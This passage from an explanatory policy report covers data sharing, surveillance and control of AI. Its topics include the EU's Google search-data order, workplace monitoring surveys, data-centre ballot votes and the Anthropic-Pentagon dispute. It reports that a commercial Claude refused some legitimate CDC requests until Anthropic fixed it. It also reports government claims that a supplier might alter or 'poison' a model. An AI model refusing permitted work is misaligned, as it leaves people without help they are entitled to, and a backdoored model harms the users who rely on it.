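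The legal dispute is about when data counts as anonymous. Google argues that identifying a person must be practically impossible before the data leaves its computers, and that a contract can't make identifiable data anonymous. The Commission says that changes to the data should remove most of the risk of identification, and that contracts and audits can reduce the rest to an insignificant level. It also requires anonymity only for the person who searched. If somebody looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to protect the searcher's identity but can leave Mbappé's name in the query. The GDPR still applies to how buyers use the name.

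In May, Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, sent the Commission the board's comments on a draft of the order. The board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepted that contracts could help protect privacy in this case because a binding order would impose them. But it wanted most of the protection to come from changes to the data, and warned that the same approach might not be enough elsewhere. It also said that giving chatbots access could create new ways to identify people, and declined to endorse the draft as a whole.

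The Commission then tightened the rules. Wolters Kluwer notes that the draft required groups of only 50 users, compared with 1,000 in the final order, and would have given buyers the exact time of each search. A buyer could identify people by matching those times to another log of their activity. Researchers identified customers in a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset partly by comparing the dates of their film ratings with public reviews.

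The new method deliberately keeps unusual combinations of common words, which makes the data useful to rivals but can still expose a searcher. A query such as "divorced dentist with twins" contains only common words, yet it might describe just one person in a small town. Belonging to a group of 1,000 people doesn't protect a searcher if the words of her query identify her.

Google told journalists in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries in the proposed dataset to named users, sometimes along with details such as a pregnancy. The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months on its tests and used 10 to 15 engineers as well as outside experts. It also said Google had picked the worst cases and ignored the contracts and security controls that would bind a real buyer.

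The Commission's experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. For queries on similar topics in a group of 1,000, their guesses were right as little as 10% of the time, and for unrelated queries they did barely better than chance. This matters because the users in AOL's 2006 release were easy to identify mainly through their long search histories. But Google found that the experts' report understated one success rate, giving 20% for very similar queries in a group of 5,000 when the correct figure was about 50%.

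Google's test shows that a determined person could identify a few people, while the Commission's test suggests that identifying many would be difficult. Both results can be true. Google tested the weaker draft of the rules, and the final version has larger groups, so the danger is probably lower now. Independent researchers should test the final dataset before any company receives it, because both Google and the Commission have positions to defend.

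Groups outside the case disagree about how to make the trade-off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre in Washington, called the proposed measures an important first step but asked for clearer rules on what Google must share, how it anonymises the data and how the sharing works in practice. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank sceptical of the DMA, has long argued that forced sharing and interoperability create privacy and security risks that supporters of these measures underestimate. On this view, each new holder of sensitive data is another target for hackers, even if it obeys its contract.

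DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy, supports the order. Its policy manager, Aurélien Mähl, had complained in 2025 that Google's method deleted more than 99% of distinct queries. DuckDuckGo hopes to receive the data, so its support is no more neutral than Google's opposition. But its support weakens the idea that anyone who cares about privacy must oppose sharing.

### The campaign against the order and its enforcement

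Besides arguing its own case to the Commission, Google contacted more than 60 outside groups and academics during the public consultation and encouraged them to respond, PPC Land reports. At least 30 of them made submissions or contacted the Commission, mostly with views like Google's. At least 18 respondents had a recent tie to the company, such as funding or membership, and Google confirmed that it had paid several for taking part. One leaflet warned that the data would be released "in the wild", although only audited companies could receive it.

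*EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (Hirst, 2026) reports that the American government also lobbied hard on Google's behalf. The Commission issued the order anyway, which counts against the view that the largest firms always escape public control. By then, however, Google had kept rivals from getting useful data for more than two years.

On 29 September 2026 Google announced that it had challenged the order in court. It also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data sharing while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A suspension could delay the start of the sharing, which the Commission has set for January 2027.

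If sharing goes ahead, much will depend on information that only Google has. Mähl said on a podcast that buyers face strict audits, while no outside auditor checks Google's costs or the filters it uses to remove searches. Wolters Kluwer makes a similar criticism of the price rules. The fees will be trivial for Google, so it has little to gain from selling the data and a strong reason to delay it, make it expensive or make it less useful. European regulators built their own cost models when they set the prices that phone companies charge each other. The Commission can audit Google's figures and demand a new calculation, but only if it notices a problem.

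Nobody has yet measured how sharing the data affects competition. The search experiments suggest that better results alone would win few users from Google. Earlier remedies also suggest that users are hard to win from Google. PPC Land cites a University of Antwerp analysis that found the DMA had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser while Google kept roughly 90% of the search market. The Commission has to evaluate the order by July 2028. It could learn most by comparing each buyer's search results before and after the buyer gets the data, and by checking separately whether the buyer gains users.

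### Opening Android to rival assistants

On the day it issued the search order, the Commission told Google to open parts of Android, the operating system on about 60% of Europeans' phones. The order covers 11 features that matter to AI services, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on interoperability. From July 2027, people will be able to wake a rival assistant with a spoken phrase, as they can with "Hey Google", and let it act inside other apps. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives the examples of booking a taxi and suggesting replies to messages.

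Data sharing gives a rival a copy of old records. Interoperability lets the rival's product do what Google's can, so the rival can collect its own records from people who choose it. Interoperability could therefore weaken the advantage that Colville expects Google and Microsoft to have in personal agents. But the order would do little to reduce surveillance, because any company whose assistant can read somebody's messages can learn the same things about them.

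Google has appealed against this order too. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's argument that Android is already open to other services. Google also says the changes would weaken Android's security. That concern is reasonable, since a thief could exploit an app that can act inside other apps. The Commission says the order includes safeguards for privacy and security. But Google's own assistant already has this kind of access, so the question is what another company must prove to get it too.

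### Meta's "pay or consent" model and the cloud companies

In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to accept personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram or to pay a monthly subscription. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to get consent before it combines personal data from different services, and to offer people who refuse an equivalent service that uses less of their data. In April 2025 the Commission ruled that Meta had not given people this choice, and fined it €200 million.

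The fine was little more than 0.1% of Meta's annual revenue, so the change to the service may matter more. Meta committed to letting Europeans choose, from January 2026, to share less data and see less personalised advertising without paying. The DMA rule also covers data that Meta collects on its own services, which Apple's prompt does not. If many people choose the new option, Meta's European revenue will show more clearly how much its business depends on personal profiles.

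The Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA in December 2026, after investigations it had opened in November 2025. It opened them because neither service met the Act's usual numerical tests, which depend partly on counting users, and a cloud service can be essential to millions of people who have no account with it. The Commission is separately investigating whether duties written mainly for app stores, search engines and social networks suit cloud computing, where a customer's main difficulty may be the cost of moving its software and data to another supplier.

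## Surveys of employers, users and voters

Surveys and local votes provide evidence of how extensively software now records people at work and how much control the public wants over such systems.

### Software that manages workers

The best international figures on monitoring at work come from the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's 2024 telephone survey of 6,047 managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, all at firms with at least 20 employees.

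Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job. The survey covered 15 such uses. Four instruct workers, for instance by setting their schedules. Seven monitor them, for instance by recording their speed, location or the tone of their calls. The other four evaluate them, for instance by ranking them or punishing poor work.

| Firms that provide tools | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
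|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Four European countries (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Firms that automate instructions usually monitor workers too. In Europe, the share of firms with tools for instructing workers and the share with tools for monitoring them add up to 136%, but only 79% of firms have any tool. At least 57% must therefore have both, which is more than four in five of the firms that automate instructions. The same calculation for Japan gives at least two-thirds.

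This supports the first link in the argument, that automation produces records, but a single survey can't show which came first. Firms with modern software may have more of both. Employers also seem to choose what they record. European firms were less likely to collect health information, locations or the content of calls and emails than to record working time or finished tasks. The OECD suggests that regulation, workers' attitudes and negotiations with staff may explain these differences.

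The definition of algorithmic management is broad enough to include software that collects data about workers without analysing it, so an electronic time clock could make a firm an adopter. EPRS's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites other surveys that put adoption at 14.5% and 51.3%. The American answers are also surprisingly high. According to the OECD, 76% of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, on a list that includes monitoring workers' fatigue. Some managers may have said yes to anything that sounded familiar. But most workers also reported some electronic monitoring in a national survey by Equitable Growth (2024), an American research group.

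In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those using it saw at least one problem. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic.

None of these figures show who holds the records. If all 100 firms in a survey monitor working time, adoption is 100% whether each firm keeps the data on its own computers or all of them send it to one supplier. To test the claim about concentration, researchers would need each supplier's market share and the terms on which it can reuse its customers' data.

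One supplier can affect many workplaces. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million job applications to 156 employers, screened with the same company's algorithm. The study found clear racial disparities that the company's own audits had missed because they combined the results. But 156 employers are a tiny part of the labour market, and the study doesn't show that a few such suppliers dominate it.

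### What Americans want from companies and government

Recent surveys of the general public are mostly American. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 71% said increased use of AI would make people's personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. Most (59%) had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

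Even more people, 67%, doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. People's answers probably depend partly on who is president. Between the two surveys, the share of doubters fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

Trust in business is low by other measures too. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

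People who distrust the government may still want it to do more to regulate AI. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, 65%, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

It is easy to tell a pollster that you want more regulation, so questions that mention a trade-off are more useful. In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

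Support can fall when a proposal becomes more specific. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 citizens online from 15 to 18 June. It found 77% support for a "digital privacy bill of rights", but only 43% support for a ban on police use of facial recognition, with 35% opposed. People who disagree about what a privacy bill of rights should contain can all support the general idea.

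Some specific powers over AI are popular, however. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% would require AI companies to publish safety test results and 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. These proposals match two of the four tests of democratic control, the ability to inspect a system and to stop it.

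### Why worried people give up their data

Many people who say they are worried about privacy do little to protect it. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 71% expected AI to make their information less secure, so at least 20% fell into both groups. A fifth of adults used chatbots for medical advice. In the YouGov survey, 78% were concerned about their privacy online, but 45% had never used any of the five listed privacy tools, including private browsing and encrypted messaging.

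An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this gap between words and behaviour on thousands of students offered a digital wallet. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, found that students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for a small reward. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), they gave up their friends' contact details for free pizza.

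The students also had to choose among several wallets, which the researchers listed in random order. The order affected which wallet they picked, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made them less likely to avoid surveillance.

This evidence may mean that people don't care very much about privacy. Athey told the World Economic Forum that people generally seem unwilling to take even very small actions to protect it. YouGov's respondents were also less alarmed than the headline figure suggests. If all their personal information online became public, 39% thought it would be "annoying but not a big deal", while 44% thought it would be really bad or would ruin their lives. If so, strict privacy laws would make people give up other things for protection they wouldn't choose themselves.

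The other reading is that people are resigned or poorly informed. In a 2023 Pew survey covered by 9to5Mac (2023), 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, up from 59%, and most felt they had little or no control over it. Ipsos' *Everyone is concerned about data privacy* reports that 73% felt they lacked control, although most would still trade some data for discounts. People who expect companies to get their data anyway have little reason to refuse a discount. That expectation has some basis, since the webXray audit in California found advertising cookies on more than half of popular sites even after users had opted out.

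The MIT results weaken both readings. If the order of a list can change which wallet a student picks, the choice is a poor measure of how much that student values privacy. But ignorance can't fully explain the choices. In a later version of the study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), students who received more information about the privacy trade-offs were no less likely to act against their stated preferences.

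Another weakness of the pizza result as evidence of indifference is that the student who got the pizza gave up friends' privacy. The result may reflect how people treat other people's data more than how they value their own.

The evidence suggests that people accept tracking more from resignation than from indifference, though a large minority may not mind it. When Apple let iPhone users refuse tracking with one tap, many did. Refusing took almost no effort, and they had some reason to think it would work.

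People who give away their data may still want a law against collecting it, because a law would apply to everyone at once. A person who refuses alone loses the service, and companies can still learn a lot about her from data on people like her.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans could vote on the AI industry's expansion through local measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for the election website Ballotpedia.

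| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, public votes on large projects, or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory measures against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory measures in favour of data centres | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning, permission or negotiating terms for data centres | 6 | Failed |
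| Extra review of industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Harwood was the industry's only win. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so they didn't directly stop anything.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across 41 local measures opposed data centre development. The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, and 21 were in Ohio. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and the rest were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. The local votes may therefore exaggerate national opposition, but probably not by much.

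Voters were mainly worried about how a data centre would affect the place where they lived. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists concerns about water and electricity use, noise, land use and pressure on the local grid. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up their utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door.

Local measures in Ohio regulate how much land, power and water developments use. Grove City will now require a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water daily. Four other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. These bans apply regardless of what a data centre is used for, so they would block a 30-megawatt centre that forecasts hurricanes but allow a 20-megawatt one that stores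 location records for a data broker.

A company that loses a town's vote on a data center can build it elsewhere. People in the town can go on using the same chatbot, and the company can keep the same records of what they type. Voters could decide whether to accept the building and its demand for electricity and water, but they had no say in what the models do or what data the company uses to train them.

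If enough places refuse data centres, the votes could still make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which might slow the whole AI industry. A campaign against big technology companies could also leave the market more concentrated, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own many data centres, while newcomers need to build or rent them.

### Votes on cameras and chatbots

Two communities voted on surveillance itself that day. League City, a suburb of Houston, had 55 Flock Safety cameras that photographed passing cars and recorded their number plates, locations and times. More than 400 agencies could use the records. The city's voters answered a nonbinding question on whether the police should continue to use such cameras on public roads. *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026) gives unofficial results of 25,436 against and 21,673 in favour.

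The city council had promised to follow the result, and its resolution called for removing or covering the cameras within 72 hours of certification. Voters in York, Maine, also voted to remove their town's cameras and to require a public vote before it installs any new surveillance technology.

Lipton (2026) writes in the EFF's *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* that voters "overwhelmingly" rejected automated licence plate reader (ALPR) cameras. In League City, however, the vote was 54% to 46%, much closer than the average vote on data centres. Many residents evidently thought the cameras' help in solving crimes was worth the loss of privacy. The mayor said the cameras worked and also raised privacy concerns.

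Unlike the data centre measures, these votes stopped a particular kind of recording. They did so only locally, so cameras in another town can still record a driver from League City.

In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced a joint California ballot initiative on chatbots for minors, having previously filed competing initiatives. The joint initiative would have restricted what chatbots could show children, banned the sale of children's data without parental consent and required independent safety audits, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Voters would have voted yes or no on rules that one of the regulated companies had helped to negotiate.

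## Cases in which governments and AI firms contested control

Voters can remove a town's number-plate cameras, but they never vote on most uses of AI by governments and large companies. Public disputes between a government and a company make it easier to see who controls these uses, but such disputes are unusual. If ten companies sell AI to an army and nine quietly drop their conditions, only the tenth is likely to end up in court. A single case can therefore show that a government punished a supplier, or that a judge stopped it, but not how often either happens.

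### Anthropic's two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

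In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's AI model, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

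The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the dispute was less about any planned operation than about who would decide on such uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

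Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### What each side could see and stop

| | Anthropic | The Pentagon | Congress and the public |
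|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude | Could test each model before using it, but not fully explain its answers | Learned of the terms mostly from news reports and court filings |
| Limit | Only by contract | By its own rules and orders | By law, but Congress had passed none on the disputed uses |
| Redirect | By training a new version | By giving Claude new tasks or buying another model | By law |
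| Stop | Could withhold the next version, but not shut down one in use | Could remove Claude from its systems | Congress could forbid a use or refuse to pay for it |

Anthropic had less control over Claude than the Pentagon first suggested. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote in March that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not do this, which the government did not rebut. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had deliberately "poisoned".

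The Pentagon had better reasons to worry about depending on a supplier. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. An officer could reasonably object to having to make that call in an emergency.

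### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The evidence included an email about a new contract, in which Michael told Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, "I think we are very close here."

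The other law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision under this law by two to one. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old one forever.

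The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception and did not cover openly enforcing a restriction. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

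The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling set aside Hegseth's much wider ban, which would have made contractors stop using Claude even for unrelated business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured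 the executive.

### Whether a government or a company should set the limits

The government's argument rests on elections, because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control of the military belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that military planners face uncertainty if a supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. The argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits were wise, since a company that can refuse to support surveillance could also refuse to support the defence of an ally its owners dislike.

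The argument for Anthropic starts from gaps in the law. "All lawful uses" includes everything Congress has not yet forbidden, and legislators may take years to respond to a new technology. Until they do, a company's refusal can delay a harmful use and make the public aware of it. The refusal also does not have to override an elected government. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose one.

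Both arguments have weaknesses. An elected government includes Congress as well as the president, and the Pentagon's clause would have let the executive decide alone wherever Congress had passed no law. Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for a law because citizens could not enforce them, Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed them, and the company could have dropped them as it had dropped others. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If one of them will do the work, a refusal protects people only until the Pentagon switches suppliers.

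The case for letting the Pentagon choose its tools is strong, but it doesn't justify punishing a company that refuses. The appeals court's best answer was that changing suppliers would not have been enough, because contractors had built Claude into other products. That could justify removing Claude from defence systems, but not telling a contractor to stop using it for payroll.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they choose targets. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of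 AI*, to put strong limits in the annual defence bill.

### Personal data that governments can buy

The Pentagon's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal is only partly reassuring, because American agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of information about people.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records collected through apps and advertising auctions. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought, and that its staff had searched Americans' location data five times in two and a half years.

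A panel advising the director of national intelligence examined intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data in a report released in 2023. It pointed out that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet phones had much the same effect. The panel found the data valuable for intelligence work, but also found that the agencies did not know how much they were buying and recommended that they find out. Without a record of its purchases, even an agency's own managers would have trouble inspecting what it does.

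There is a reasonable case for letting the police buy the data, since a foreign government or a private detective can often buy the same records and it would be odd if only the police could not. But the police can arrest people, which a private detective can't, and buying the records lets an agency avoid the judge who would otherwise ask why it wanted them.

AI makes this gap more important. If an agency bought a year of location records for a million phones, analysts could study a few hundred of those phones, but software could search all of them and list everyone who had visited both a mosque and a protest. Every record might have been bought lawfully, so a clause allowing "all lawful uses" could permit the search.

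Regulators and legislators have tried to limit the sale of personal data to government agencies, with little success. In December 2024 the FTC acted against the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold location data to government agencies. Its order restricted their use of sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Earlier that year the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill requiring agencies to get a warrant or court order for many data purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

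The sellers in this market are mostly small companies, and the state is the buyer that gains power over citizens. This supports the link between surveillance and data power, but not in the way critics of the largest platforms usually describe.

### Governments that rely on Palantir

Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's separate records and lets staff search them together. A police force might connect its arrest reports, vehicle registrations and phone records, so that an officer who types a name sees all three. Palantir says that its customers own and control the data, and that the software logs who looked at what. On that account, it isn't a surveillance capitalist in Zuboff's sense, because it sells software and services rather than selling advertisers predictions about people.

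The US Army still depends considerably on Palantir. In August 2025 it combined 75 contracts with the company into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army expected discounts and faster purchases, and it does not have to spend the full amount. But after thousands of staff have learned the software and engineers have connected hundreds of databases to it, replacing it would be slow even if the contract allowed the Army to leave immediately.

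The Anthropic dispute also shows that other companies can stand between an AI developer and the government using its model. The Pentagon used Claude partly through contractors. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about how its technology had been used in the operation.

A German case shows that a court can limit this kind of system without breaking up its supplier. The state of Hesse let its police use Palantir's software to look for connections between people, including people not suspected of a crime. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's law allowed such searches too easily. It also struck down a similar law in Hamburg. Hesse wrote stricter rules and kept the software. The court could limit the searches because it was judging the law that authorised them, so it didn't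 have to rule on Palantir's trade secrets or market power.

### Police data and Chinese facial-recognition companies

Governments also collect data that companies want. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) examines what happened when Chinese police gave facial-recognition companies access to police data.

A company that wins a police contract gains money, prestige and a large customer, any of which could help it grow. To separate these benefits from the value of the data, the researchers compared contracts from police in areas with many surveillance cameras with contracts from police in areas with few. Both kinds gave a company a government customer, but only the first gave it a lot of video. The researchers then counted the new government and commercial software products that each company registered before and after its contract.

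Companies with data-rich contracts later produced substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor ones. A company could, for instance, train an algorithm to recognise faces in police video, then use what it had learned in a product for shops. The data could serve both purposes because the police work did not use it up, which is the nonrivalry Jones and Tonetti describe.

Police in places with many cameras may have chosen companies that were already about to grow. The researchers checked for differences in growth before the contracts and for other explanations, such as extra money, and these didn't account for the result. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that data from one market can help an AI company in another.

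The same may not happen with language models, which learn mostly from text, or in a country where police can't share video so freely. In this case, the state controlled the data and could decide which companies benefited, which complicates the idea that private companies build up data and then escape state control.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a related study by the same researchers and Andrew Kao, found that local unrest led Chinese police to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced protest. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative. A government with power over AI companies can direct them towards controlling its own citizens, so public power over these companies is not the same as democratic control.

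### Lobbying and election money

In the United States, AI companies try to influence the rules before any dispute reaches a court. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, well above what either spent in 2024.

Election spending has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws, and opposes candidates who favour stricter regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

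These sums don't measure how much influence the companies gained. Donors often support candidates who already agree with them, so a favorable vote after a donation is weak evidence of influence. AI companies also fund opposing groups, such as Leading the Future and Public First Action.

Technology companies have had mixed results so far in trying to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, which several technology companies had wanted. That September California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, though its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier after heavy industry opposition. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies that had supported the ban part of what they wanted.

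### How senators talked about AI

Companies can also influence legislators by shaping how they understand a technology. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated.

The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that it might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

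Speakers at the hearings also described AI as unstoppable. Nvidia's chief scientist said the genie was already out of the bottle, an image Senator Cory Booker had used two hearings earlier. Witnesses and senators also tied AI to national values. The head of one AI company warned against China's "state-driven approach", and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party.

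Leach argues that these ideas made slowing or limiting AI seem impossible or un-American. The hearings do show that the industry had good access to legislators. Leach counts ten of 16 witnesses as industry representatives, but elsewhere puts the number who testified at 21. The ten appear to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach classes as both academic and industry witnesses. Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he was not repeating the companies' position.

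Similar wording among senators and companies doesn't show who influenced whom. Booker used the genie image before Nvidia's witness did. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush without enough law enforcers, which sounds more like a case for regulation than against it. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body. Congress did not adopt the plan, but these senators were clearly willing to consider strict rules. Leach's assumption that AI's promised abilities were mostly hype also looks less plausible now that AI has made large gains in mathematics and science.

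### The EU's Digital Omnibus

European officials have been more receptive to the companies' complaints about regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws. The Commission said that overlapping rules were holding back European companies and that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

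One proposal would narrow what counts as personal data. If an advertising company knew that a phone had visited a clinic but had no realistic way to find out whose phone it was, the record would not be personal data for that company, even if the phone's maker could name the owner. The Commission said this followed a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. The privacy group noyb objected that companies could escape the law by saying they don't know people's names, even though they can still track and target them. Europe's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change, which they thought went beyond the ruling.

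Under another proposal, a company could rely on its "legitimate interest" to train or run AI on personal data without asking for consent. It would have to limit the data it used and let people object. Data protection authorities had already accepted that this could be lawful in some cases, and Meta had begun training on Europeans' public posts on the same basis in 2025. The Commission presented the proposal mainly as a clarification. Critics replied that a right to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know a company has their data, or who appears in a photograph somebody else posted.

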